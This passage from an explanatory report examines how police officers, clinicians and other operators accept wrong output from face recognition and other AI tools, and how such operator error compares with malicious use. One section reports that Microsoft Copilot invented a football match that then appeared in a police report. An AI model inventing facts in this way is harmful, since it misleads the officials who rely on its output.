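The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) counts 15 people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after a false face recognition match. Several spent months in jail. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, represents some of the 15. These arrests happened despite safeguards that should make criminal justice better than an intelligence agency at catching a computer's mistake. A detective needs evidence to arrest someone, a judge may have to approve a warrant, and a defence lawyer can challenge the case in court.

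### What a face search returns

A detective searching for a suspect uploads an image, such as a still from a security camera. The software scores every photo in a database for similarity to the face in the image and displays the highest-scoring photos as a ranked candidate list. The detective then decides whether any of them shows the suspect. Because the software ranks photos by resemblance, it can return a full list even when the suspect isn't in the database.

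A larger database is more likely to contain the suspect, but it is also more likely to contain a stranger who closely resembles the suspect. If one person in 100,000 looks enough like the suspect to fool a detective, the chance of at least one such lookalike is about 10% among 10,000 strangers and about 92% among 250,000. Good software will put the lookalike near the top of its list of possible matches.

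A person's likeness to the face on a video is a second, independent reason for suspicion if a fingerprint has already led the detective to that person. But if a face search produced the name, the likeness is the only reason, and the detective shouldn't count the search result and the resemblance as separate evidence.

Detectives can easily count the same resemblance as evidence twice when they ask a witness to confirm a face recognition match. The ACLU of Minnesota describes photo lineups that police built from a face recognition lead and five filler photos. If all six people looked equally like the culprit, a witness who guessed would pick an innocent suspect one time in six. But the software chose the suspect from thousands of faces for looking like the culprit, so the suspect will probably stand out. "Of course they're going to pick him," says Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitnesses,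 in The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025). The witness then seems to confirm the match, but both the witness and the software have responded to the same resemblance.

### How well people choose from the list

Standard tests of face recognition software leave out the person who uses it, but White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested users in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. They used commercial software to search more than a million Australian passport photos for the eight faces most similar to each applicant. In half the lists, they replaced the weakest match with an earlier photo of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say the applicant was not there.

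| Group | People tested | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist face examiners | 7 | 69.1% |
| Passport officers | 24 | 48.1% |
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |

Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%. The passport officers used this software at work, yet they did no better than untrained people. Length of service made no difference either, although individual staff scored from 20% to 85%.

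The specialists overlooked the applicant as often as everyone else did, but they picked the wrong person about 20 percentage points less often. Picking the wrong person can lead to a wrongful arrest. With only seven specialists, the experiment cannot show whether training made them better or whether they already had a talent for the work.

White and colleagues think the size of the database made the task harder. In an earlier experiment with ten-photo lineups, people made errors 30% of the time. The passport photos were taken years apart, which makes the same person harder to recognise, but that cannot explain the errors on lists that did not include the applicant. Participants were slightly more accurate with non-white applicants (52%) than with white ones (48%). This may be because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, which gives the software more white lookalikes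 to choose from. If so, a group that is over-represented in a police mugshot database would face more convincing false matches.

The experiment measured how well people compare faces, not whether they deferred to the software. Detectives have more than 18 seconds, but they often start from a much worse image than the experiment used. The Post reports that nobody has independently tested how accurate the technology is as police typically use it.

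In a real case, too, an expert chose the wrong person. A trained image examiner for the state of Michigan looked through hundreds of candidates in the search for a watch thief and chose Robert Williams, later describing how well his lips, cheeks and facial hair matched. Detroit police arrested him partly because of her finding.

### How a stated result changes the comparison

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested whether people defer to an earlier judgment when comparing faces. They gave 376 volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper, with no time limit, and asked how certain they were that each pair showed the same person. Some saw only the faces. Others also saw a label saying that a computer or a person had already judged the pair to be the same or different. For each pair, about half of these volunteers saw a wrong label.

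| Label on the pair | Different people judged to be the same | Same person judged to be the same |
|---|---|---|
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| No label | 19% | 70% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

A label could distract people from the faces, making them worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones, or it could change their threshold, meaning how much resemblance they require before calling two faces the same. Howard and colleagues used signal detection theory to estimate these effects separately. People's ability to tell the pairs apart hardly changed, but their threshold fell when the label was "same person" and rose when it was "different people". Telling an officer to look harder may therefore do little good, because the officer may already be looking carefully but accepting a weaker likeness.

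Labels from a person and from a computer had almost the same effect, even though more volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify faces than a computer's. So an officer who hears that a colleague has confirmed a match may be a poor check on that colleague.

The effect was modest, at six extra false matches per 100 pairs of different people, but conditions in police work could increase it. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that people relied more on the algorithm when the faces were masked. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports a similar effect from deadlines. However, *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that the software helped users catch rare cases in which two photos showed different people,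 although it could also bias them.

### The known wrongful arrests

The Post found 75 police departments that use face recognition. Forty shared records of cases that led to arrests, and 23 of those departments gave enough detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Officers at 15 of the 23 had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, mostly against department policy. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

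A department could be among the 15 because of a single case, so the figure does not show in what share of arrests officers skipped the check. Not all of those arrested were innocent. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested four people this way, and one pleaded guilty.

In January 2025, the Post reported eight known wrongful arrests. In spring 2026, *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, by Yu and Wessler for the ACLU, listed 14. The longer list does not prove that errors are becoming more frequent, since the latest addition, Kimberlee Williams, was arrested in 2021. The lists also differ in whom they include. The Post's has Jason Vernau, a Miami man whom the software identified correctly from bank footage. The bank had sent police the wrong clip, which showed him cashing a legitimate cheque, and officers never checked the time stamp.

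Nobody can turn these counts into an error rate. An earlier Post investigation, which the AI Incident Database lists, found that police had arrested hundreds of people after a face recognition lead but seldom disclosed that they had used the software. Someone who pleads guilty to a minor charge may never learn that software suggested their name. Police also credit the technology with solving difficult cases. After the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, federal investigators used it alongside phone location data and social media posts, and secured more than 1,200 convictions.

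In the known wrongful arrests, information that pointed away from the suspect was often easy to find.

| Person arrested | Police force that sought the arrest | Contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks, 2019 | Woodbridge, New Jersey | DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else |
| Porcha Woodruff, 2023 | Detroit, Michigan | She was eight months pregnant, unlike the suspect |
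| Robert Dillon, 2024 | Jacksonville Beach, Florida | He lived more than 300 miles away, and a number-plate search found no sign of his car nearby |
| Trevis Williams, 2025 | New York City | He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect |
| Angela Lipps, 2025 | Fargo, North Dakota | Her bank records put her in Tennessee at the time |

The details of Dillon's case come from his lawyers, including the ACLU of Florida. Lipps spent six months in jail and is suing Fargo and one of its detectives. Ratanpal (2026) reports in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* that the police first denied any wrongdoing but the chief admitted errors in March 2026.

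Most of those arrested were Black, including seven of the Post's eight. Federal tests in 2019 found that some software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Black and Asian people than it was to misidentify white men. The arrests fit that finding, but they cannot show how much of the pattern comes from the software, because who is in the databases and how officers judge the matches may also contribute.

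Kimberlee Williams's case shows how a face match can seem more reliable as people pass it on. A bank investigator emailed a national list of police and private investigators a picture of the suspect in a series of Maryland bank frauds. Somebody on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The bank investigator told police in one Maryland county that face recognition software had identified her, without saying who had run the search. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case. Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail.

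A recent court ruling may make detectives more careful. Alain Vizcay Osorio is suing a detective in Florence, Kentucky, over an arrest for cheque fraud in 2024. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge held that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", but did not decide whether the detective did what Osorio alleges.

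### Christopher Gatlin's case, check by check

The Post's most detailed case began in December 2020, when two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform near St. Louis. Detective Matthew Shute studied the video, visited homeless shelters and repeatedly called Feldman, whose brain injury had left him with almost no memory of the attack. Months later, Shute tried face recognition.

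Shute first skipped the check on image quality. The software's manual called for a high-quality image, but he uploaded a blurry still of a man in a hood and a surgical mask. The software searched more than 250,000 mugshots and returned several names, including Gatlin's.

The next safeguard was independent evidence. City policy warned officers that results "should not be used as the sole basis for any decision". Shute later acknowledged that Gatlin had no apparent connection to the scene and no history of violence. Gatlin owned a truck and rarely took public transport, but officers did not approach him until eight months after the crime, when he could no longer be sure where he had been that day.

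The detectives then went to Feldman, who told them he still remembered very little. They showed him six photos. He put Gatlin's in the discard pile and pointed to another man. A third officer was there to run the lineup impartially, but Detective Matthew Welle stepped in and encouraged Feldman to imagine the men in stocking caps. Feldman then picked Gatlin, and Welle told him to circle the photo and sign it. An impartial lineup would have ended with no identification or with Feldman identifying another man, and either result should have made the detectives doubt the match.

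The complaint against Gatlin said only that he "has been identified", so a reader could not tell that the identification began with software and an image of a masked face. The arresting officers asked Gatlin if he had a metro card in his wallet and handcuffed him even though he said no.

Prosecutors also missed a check. A police report mentioned a video of the lineup, but the prosecutor learned of it only when an officer brought it up in a deposition months later. A judge watched the video in February 2024 and immediately excluded the identification. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next month. Gatlin had spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release.

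Shute had received written warnings about the software, so ignorance of its limits does not fully explain what he did. When Gatlin's lawyer asked him in court whether he thought this was a reliable way to identify a suspect, he answered, "I do not." Some of the errors were also of a kind much older than AI. Mistaken witnesses had contributed to the convictions in 986 of the exonerations in the United States between 1989 and the Post's report, more than a quarter of the total. But without the search, the detectives would probably never have shown Feldman Gatlin's photo.

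### A football match that never happened

Language models can put false claims into police work even when they don't name a suspect. On 16 October 2025, a safety advisory group run by the city council in Birmingham, England, advised that fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should get no tickets for an upcoming football match there against Aston Villa. After public criticism, the group asked West Midlands Police for a written report so that it could reconsider the matter. The report, dated 24 October, said that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United in November 2023, but no such match had taken place.

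Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reports in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026) that someone at the force told him the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI chatbot. West Ham's fixtures are public, so anyone could have checked it in a minute. If nobody did, this was automation bias in the weak, negligent form that Jovchevski and colleagues describe.

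Copilot was a small part of the problem. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report and linked only this one to AI. The report also said that 5,000 Dutch officers had policed an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam, while the Dutch police put the number at 1,200. It said Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river, but the evidence showed that someone had thrown a Maccabi fan into a canal. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had led the force to overstate the fans' part in the disorder, but he saw no sign of malign intent by individual officers.

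The invented match also came too late to explain the original decision, since the police did not mention it in their briefing on 16 October. Cooke thought the report's errors would already have been in commanders' minds when they recommended the ban, but he did not say when the force ran the Copilot search. The invented match posed a clearer danger to the second decision, because the group intended to rely on the written report.

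The force had people whose job was to prevent this, but some of the material never went through its intelligence unit. The commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report, which the force's most senior leaders approved.

Chief Constable Craig Guildford told both the inspectors and MPs that the force had not used AI. He blamed a Google search, then admitted in a letter to MPs that the source was Copilot, according to Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). As with the US military's strike in Iraq, outsiders could not rely on the organisation's first account of whether it had used AI. Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood said she had lost confidence in Guildford. She could not dismiss him because that power belonged to an elected local commissioner. Black Country Radio's *Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood says she has no confidence in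 police chief* reports that she planned to change the law.

### Following advice that fits a hunch

Automation bias and confirmation bias can have opposite effects when a tool disagrees with an officer. Automation bias leads the officer to give up a sound judgement because the tool contradicts it. An officer with confirmation bias discounts the tool when it contradicts a hunch and trusts it when it agrees, which researchers call selective adherence.

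Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested 124 Dutch police officers for both in *‘Just like I thought’* (2023). Each officer read up to three scenarios in which suspects were fleeing a burglary, a cash-machine robbery or a stabbing. A mock AI system recommended one of two places to intercept them, sometimes with a short explanation. The researchers knew from earlier interviews which place would fit officers' professional judgement. For example, robbers usually flee by motorway, so a position near the motorway seemed right.

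Officers rated their trust in the recommendation at about 5.3 out of 7 when it matched their professional judgement and 4.9 when it did not. Explanations made no significant difference. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it.

Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust and follow advice that confirms what they already thought, but the results support a weaker claim. Officers' trust in advice that went against their professional judgement was still well above the midpoint of the scale, and the study mainly compared trust, not how often officers followed each kind of advice. In their model, one extra point of trust raised the odds of following advice by about 28%. If trust were the only influence, the difference in trust between the two kinds of advice (4.9 versus 5.3) would raise the odds by only about 10%. The scenarios also had no right answer,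 so the study cannot show whether officers' resistance to the tool prevented errors or caused them.

Still, even a moderate tendency of this kind matters to a safeguard that relies on the officer to disagree. In the extreme case, officers always go with their hunch. Suppose a tool chooses between two locations 1,000 times and is wrong 100 times, while the officers' hunches are wrong 20% of the time. If the two sets of errors are independent, the officers will reject 80 of the 100 wrong recommendations, which looks like good oversight. But they will also reject 180 of the 900 right ones. They end up with 200 errors, as many as they would have made without the tool.

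The safeguard is weaker if the tool and the officers make the same mistakes. A program trained on past arrests may send officers to the neighbourhoods they already suspect. If their hunches matched 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations, they would reject only 40. They would also feel surer of the other 60, because the computer had produced the same answer. Selten and colleagues point out that officers may also reject a fairer program's advice because it departs from their own bias.

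Training officers to distrust computers would reduce automation bias, but it could make selective adherence worse by giving them another reason to dismiss advice they dislike. Explaining the advice may not help either. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested a crime-prediction tool on retired police officers and members of the public. Explanations that combined text and pictures raised the officers' trust without improving their decisions.

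The police organisation can also affect how freely officers disagree with a system. Selten and colleagues cite research on similar crime-prediction systems, which found that Dutch police treated theirs as a "helping hand", while German officers could not depart from their system's recommendations as easily.

The Dutch officers could compare the advice with their professional experience. But a detective who turns to face recognition often has no suspect, as Shute had none after months of work, and so has no other theory to cast doubt on the first name the software supplies. That name becomes the theory to confirm. When Feldman pointed to a different man, the detectives could have treated his choice as evidence against the match, but they continued the lineup until he chose Gatlin.

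## How operator error and malicious use compare in frequency and severity

The cases from medicine, targeting, intelligence and policing show that well-meaning operators accept wrong advice, sometimes with terrible results. They don't show whether such errors cause more total harm than malicious use. Several databases sort AI risks and incidents by intent, so they are the obvious place to look for totals.

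### Counts by intent

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gathers 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. Its published breakdown by intent is 34% intentional, 35% unintentional and 31% other or unspecified. Overreliance and unsafe use make up 4% of the entries, compared with 16% for malicious actors and misuse. These are shares of the risks that people have written about, so bioweapons and overreliance can each add an entry even if one harm happens every day and the other has never happened.

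The AI Incident Database instead counts events in which AI systems reportedly caused harm or nearly did. One of its pages classifies 988 incidents, of which 560 (57%) were unintentional, 416 (42%) intentional and 12 neither. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify 1,600 incidents from the same database, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* About half were intentional, according to the Initiative's *incident overview*. If the 1,600 include the 988 above and the labels have not changed, about 63% of the 612 additional incidents were intentional.

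In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *incident timeline*, the share of intentional incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025. The share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation also rose. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of all reported incidents.

The labels "malicious" and "unintentional" don't match the dangers that the two camps are arguing about. The malicious cases are mostly scams, whereas AI companies worry most about engineered pandemics and attacks on infrastructure. The unintentional cases include self-driving car crashes and biased hiring software, where no operator weighed any advice. In the set of 988 incidents, the five largest risk categories contain 948, which leaves at most 40 for the category that includes overreliance. Operator error could still account for more than 40, because the database might list a wrongful arrest after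 a false face match under discrimination or system failure.

### Why the shares mislead

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a raw count of incidents mixes together how readily people report them, how much people use AI and how often each use does harm. Databases built from news reports contain too many dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or diffuse harms. For example, reporters cover a fake video of a president but usually not a tumour that a doctor overlooked.

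Suppose operators make 1,000 harmful errors and the press reports 1% of them, while attackers carry out 100 attacks and the press reports 20%. A database built from press reports would then contain 10 errors and 20 attacks. Attacks would make up two-thirds of its entries, although errors were ten times as common.

Whether misuse or malfunction appears more common can depend on how researchers select incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined 9,001 incidents from three databases. Malicious actors and misuse accounted for 43% of them, and failures of AI system safety for 13%. Among the 1,901 incidents that could be compared with companies' filings to the US securities regulator, malicious actors and misuse accounted for only 8%, and safety failures for 30%. A main reason is that 1,706 of the 3,828 malicious cases had no named provider or deployer of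 the AI system, and so no company whose filings could be checked.

Organisations seldom report their own failures. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies disclosed fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents themselves. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and calls such figures severe underestimates because companies have commercial reasons to stay quiet and the law requires reports only of very serious events. Near misses are especially easy to hide. The public learned of the Chinese ship incident only because people spoke anonymously to CNN months later. Press coverage may also fall as AI becomes routine, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), so reported operator errors could decline while actual errors increase.

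Malicious use can also go unrecorded. An attacker who corrupts a hospital's data may want the result to look like a malfunction, and a detective who uses a face match as a pretext for an arrest can call it a mistake. Victims of AI-enabled scams have some reason to report them, but Bengio and colleagues still describe systematic data on the scams' frequency and severity as limited. The databases undercount both operator error and malicious use, and they cannot show which they undercount more.

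Counting incidents also treats very different harms as equal. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because a few described many users.

Severity ratings could correct for this if people applied them consistently. In a pilot described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

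### Expected harm by each route

Another approach is to estimate the harm from its parts. For operators who accept wrong advice:

expected harm = consequential uses × chance the tool is wrong × chance the operator accepts the error × chance that downstream checks miss it × severity

For attackers:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × severity

Suppose, for illustration, that operators use a tool for 20 million consequential decisions a year and the tool is wrong in 1% of them, or 200,000. Operators accept 30% of those errors, or 60,000, and downstream checks miss 0.1% of the accepted errors, leaving 60 that cause harm. In the same year, attackers make 100 attempts, of which two succeed. Operator error and malicious use then cause equal expected harm if a successful attack is 30 times as severe as a harmful operator error.

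The result depends heavily on the downstream checks. Letting only 0.1% of errors through would require, for example, three independent checks that each catch 90% of them. If two of the checks rely on the same model and miss the same errors, 1% get through, rising to 10% if all three do.

| Accepted errors that checks miss | Harmful errors a year | Severity of an attack, relative to an error, at which the routes are equal |
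|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60 | 30 times |
| 1% | 600 | 300 times |
| 10% | 6,000 | 3,000 times |

The performance of these checks is also the least well-evidenced part of the calculation. In the experiments described earlier, acceptance of wrong advice ranged from about 8% among West Point cadets to 65% among Skitka's students, a factor of eight. The evidence on downstream checks consists only of individual cases, such as the ship that officials did not board and the lineup that failed to protect Christopher Gatlin. We cannot tell from these cases whether the miss rate is 0.1% or 10%.

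Some of the 60 harmful errors would have happened without the tool. In Goddard's pooled studies, wrong computer output raised clinicians' error rate by 12 percentage points. If that figure replaced the 30% acceptance rate, 24 harmful errors would be attributed to the tool, and operator error and malicious use would do equal harm if an attack were 12 times as severe as an error. The estimate for malicious use needs the same correction, because some attacks would have succeeded without AI.

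The formula leaves out correct advice that operators reject, so people who think distrust does more harm have a fair objection to it. If operators rejected 4% of correct advice, as in the invented example near the start, that would be 792,000 rejections a year, compared with 60,000 accepted errors. Many of the rejections might be harmless or caught later, but so might many of the accepted errors.

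### What experts expect

The worst attacks could be severe enough to outweigh all of this. Suppose each of the 60 harmful errors kills one patient. An attack that would kill a million people causes the same expected harm if it has about a one in 17,000 chance of happening in a given year. If checks miss 10% of errors, and 6,000 patients die as a result, the chance would have to be about one in 167.

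*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 AI risks. The experts estimated the chance that each risk they knew about would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. For weapons and cyberattacks, the average estimate was 21.0% if companies and governments continued their existing practices. That is roughly 4.6% a year, well above one in 167 (about 0.6%), although a catastrophe under this definition could involve no deaths.

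Overreliance and unsafe use ranked only 20th of the 24 risks by severity, which supports putting malicious users first. But the experts gave every risk at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with cost-effective safeguards. By their estimates, weapons and cyberattacks are at most about four times as likely as overreliance to cause a catastrophe. False or misleading information, which includes harm to people who act on an AI system's mistakes, ranked fifth with an estimate of 12.8%. Operator error belongs partly under overreliance and partly under false information, so its rank is unclear.

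Saeri and colleagues caution that these averages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. The minimum of 5% looks especially doubtful. Experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity, and someone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely may still give it a few points, which would inflate the smallest risks most. The study is better evidence that experts take both kinds of risk seriously than it is evidence of the ratio between them.

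### Can an honest mistake cause a catastrophe?

On 9 November 1979, computer displays at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Someone had put a training scenario on the live warning system. Fighter aircraft and the president's airborne command post took off, without the president aboard. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles, and concluded within minutes that the alarm was false. NORAD later built a separate test site to keep test data off the live system.

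On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the sensors. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He also had doubts about the system, and ground radar did not confirm the launches.

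Neither case involved a malicious user or modern AI. A well-meaning person caused the false warning in 1979, and no one caused the one in 1983. In both cases, a tool gave wrong advice about a decision that could have killed many millions of people, and accepting that advice was one of the few steps left before that outcome. An operator who already controls the weapons, or advises those who do, can therefore cause severe harm without malicious intent.

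The false alarms are weaker evidence about how likely such a war is. Accepting the warning would not have launched anything by itself, because political leaders still had to decide. We can infer little about the odds from two false alarms, although people who consider malicious users the greater concern can point out that the safeguards worked both times. If each alarm had carried a 50% chance of war, there would still have been a 25% chance of avoiding war both times.

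If AI advice in command posts added a one-in-a-million annual chance of a war that kills 100 million people, it would add 100 expected deaths a year, more than the 60 from errors in the illustrative example. No experiment could detect such a small change, so estimates of this risk will always depend on judgement.

### Rare events that dominate the total

Harm is heavy-tailed when a few rare events account for much of the total. Suppose every incident kills at least one person, and the chance that it kills more than *x* people is 1/*x*^1.1. Only about one incident in 2,000 would kill more than 1,000 people, but they would account for half of all deaths. Someone who studied 500 incidents would have a 78% chance of seeing none that large and would probably underestimate the average badly.

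Rare, very large incidents probably account for much of the harm from attacks, since an attacker can choose the method and target that would do the most damage. The same may be true of errors near weapons. It is mostly not true of errors in reading scans, because each scan belongs to one patient. A database of small incidents can therefore give a reasonable idea of harm in a hospital ward, but almost no idea of harm in a command post or from bioterrorism.

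Severity ratings are too coarse to show much of the difference in harm between operator error and malicious use. The expert panel's five-level scale, set out in MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, puts 1 to 99 deaths in the third level and 100 up to a million in the fourth, so two risks in the fourth level could differ in deaths by a factor of 10,000. A slightly higher average rating could therefore mean much more harm or hardly any more.

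### One model used everywhere

Harm from medical errors can become heavy-tailed, with rare but very large incidents, if many hospitals use the same model. Suppose each of 1,000 hospitals has a 0.1% chance each year of a hidden software fault that harms 100 patients. If the hospitals use independent tools, about one of them will have such a fault each year. If they all use the same model, no patients will be harmed in most years, but about once in 1,000 years a fault will harm 100,000. The average is 100 patients a year in both cases.

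Sharing a model raises average harm if it also weakens the checks on errors. A patient who seeks a second opinion might get the same wrong answer from the same model, which removes one of the independent checks in the earlier table. Harm can also grow faster than the number of errors, because a health service that could easily treat 100 injured patients might be unable to treat 100,000.

On the other hand, a shared fault is easier to find and fix. A thousand hospitals using the same tool produce far more evidence of a fault than one does, and the maker can correct it everywhere with a single update. But this depends on hospitals reporting problems to one another or to the maker, and there is little reason to expect that they will, given how rarely companies report their own problems. A fix would also come too late if the fault did all its damage at once.

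An attacker who finds a way to make a shared model miss a certain kind of tumour, or ignore a certain kind of vehicle, can use the same method against every organisation that relies on it. Using a different model for at least one check would reduce the danger from both operator error and malicious use, if the two models do not make the same mistakes.

### Which safeguard to add next

Saeri and colleagues note that ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. That is a sensible starting point, but extra money can prevent more harm when spent on the smaller risk. Suppose attacks are expected to cause 10,000 deaths a year and operators' errors 600. If another $10 million could prevent either 0.1% of the deaths from attacks or 20% of the deaths from errors, spending it on stopping attackers would save 10 lives,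 while spending it on checking operators' decisions would save 120.

The answer would reverse if the money could reduce deaths from attacks by 5%, which would save 500 lives. The expert panel was fairly optimistic about such measures, estimating that cost-effective safeguards would cut the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks from 21% to 12%. The reductions tended to be largest for the highest initial risks, perhaps because those risks are easier to reduce or simply because there was more to cut.

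The value of a safeguard also depends on what is already in place. In the illustrative example, an independent check that catches nine errors in ten would prevent 5,400 harmful errors a year if existing checks miss 10%, but only 54 if they miss 0.1%. An organisation that has spent heavily on stopping attackers and almost nothing on helping its operators may therefore prevent more harm by doing more for operators, even if it believes attackers are the greater danger.

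Some safeguards work against both routes, so an organisation can justify them without deciding which is worse.

| Safeguard | Helps against operator error? | Helps against attackers? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check of the original evidence | Yes | Yes, if the attack relies on deceiving an honest operator |
| Limits on what can happen after a single output | Yes | Yes |
| Records of what the tool showed and who accepted it | Yes, by revealing repeated errors | Yes, by helping investigators trace an attack |
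| Testing the tool on local cases | Yes | Sometimes, if testing exposes tampering |
| Teaching operators how the tool fails | Yes, if they have time to use what they learn | Sometimes, if they can recognise false data |
| Access controls | Only when they keep out people not trained to use the tool | Yes |
| Refusing requests for help with weapons | Rarely | Yes |
| Preventing theft of the model | No | Yes |

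Safeguards against malicious use can also make operator error more likely. A filter that blocks questions about poisons may stop an attacker, but it may also send a doctor treating an overdose to an unapproved chatbot. A developer who keeps a model's weaknesses secret from attackers may leave operators unaware of them too. Telling trained operators privately would reduce this problem, but the information could still leak.

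The best safeguard also depends on who is choosing it. A hospital can do very little to prevent an engineered pandemic, so its next safeguard should probably protect patients from errors on its own wards, whatever the worldwide totals are. A company that builds AI models can refuse dangerous requests from millions of users at once, but it cannot examine a patient or review an intelligence file. A military command faces both dangers, so it has good reason to start with an independent check of the evidence, which can catch a false warning whether it comes from a training scenario, sunlight on clouds or an enemy.

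## Interface safeguards that have been tested

Checking the evidence independently takes a second person or a second source of information, and a busy ward or command post may have neither to spare. Changing the interface takes fewer resources, because one redesign reaches everyone who uses the tool. Researchers have tested several designs meant to stop people from accepting wrong advice. A fair test must also count how often people reject correct advice, because a screen that made operators distrust everything would prevent commission errors but make the tool worthless.

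### Explaining the advice

An operator might notice bad reasoning if the tool shows how it reached its answer. For medical images, a common form of explanation is a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the model. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

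*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heatmaps help. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) had caused it. They assessed two patients alone and then six with AI predictions. For three of the six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model, for example to give a high pneumonia score to anyone aged 80 or older. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

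Working alone, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how the AI changed that figure, in percentage points.

| Model | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

When the biased model was estimating age, the heatmaps clearly showed the problem by highlighting features such as bone density instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand what a heatmap shows before they can use it to spot a fault.

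In the experiment, heatmaps reduced the loss of accuracy from wrong advice by 2.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they could have recovered more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse. Clinicians who saw them still did much worse than they had done alone, so heatmaps were not a sufficient safeguard.

Heatmaps may not add much to good AI advice. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% alone to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain could easily be due to chance.

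*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. It concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but often fail to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. Very simple and very complex explanations both caused problems. In a study of 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, the simplest explanations were especially misleading when the AI was wrong. In a personnel-selection study with 1,403 participants, complex explanations increased mental load. The review excluded conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work, so it may have missed some relevant tests.

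Explaining an AI's advice can also have two opposite effects on the same person. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 online participants to classify prices with AI advice, and showed some of them which features had influenced each recommendation. The explanations directly reduced how often people abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. But they also made the AI seem more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and people who saw it that way abandoned right answers more often. The evidence for this second effect is weaker because the researchers measured these perceptions but didn't experimentally vary them.

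More information can persuade people without helping them judge. The most detailed display had this effect in the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* experiment, and extra detail may have had it in the Israeli targeting experiments.

### Explanations that make checking cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, think many explanations fail because checking them takes about as much work as doing the task alone. They propose that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, even if they do so unconsciously. In a simplified version of this idea, checking is worthwhile when

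chance that the tool is wrong × value of avoiding an error > effort of checking.

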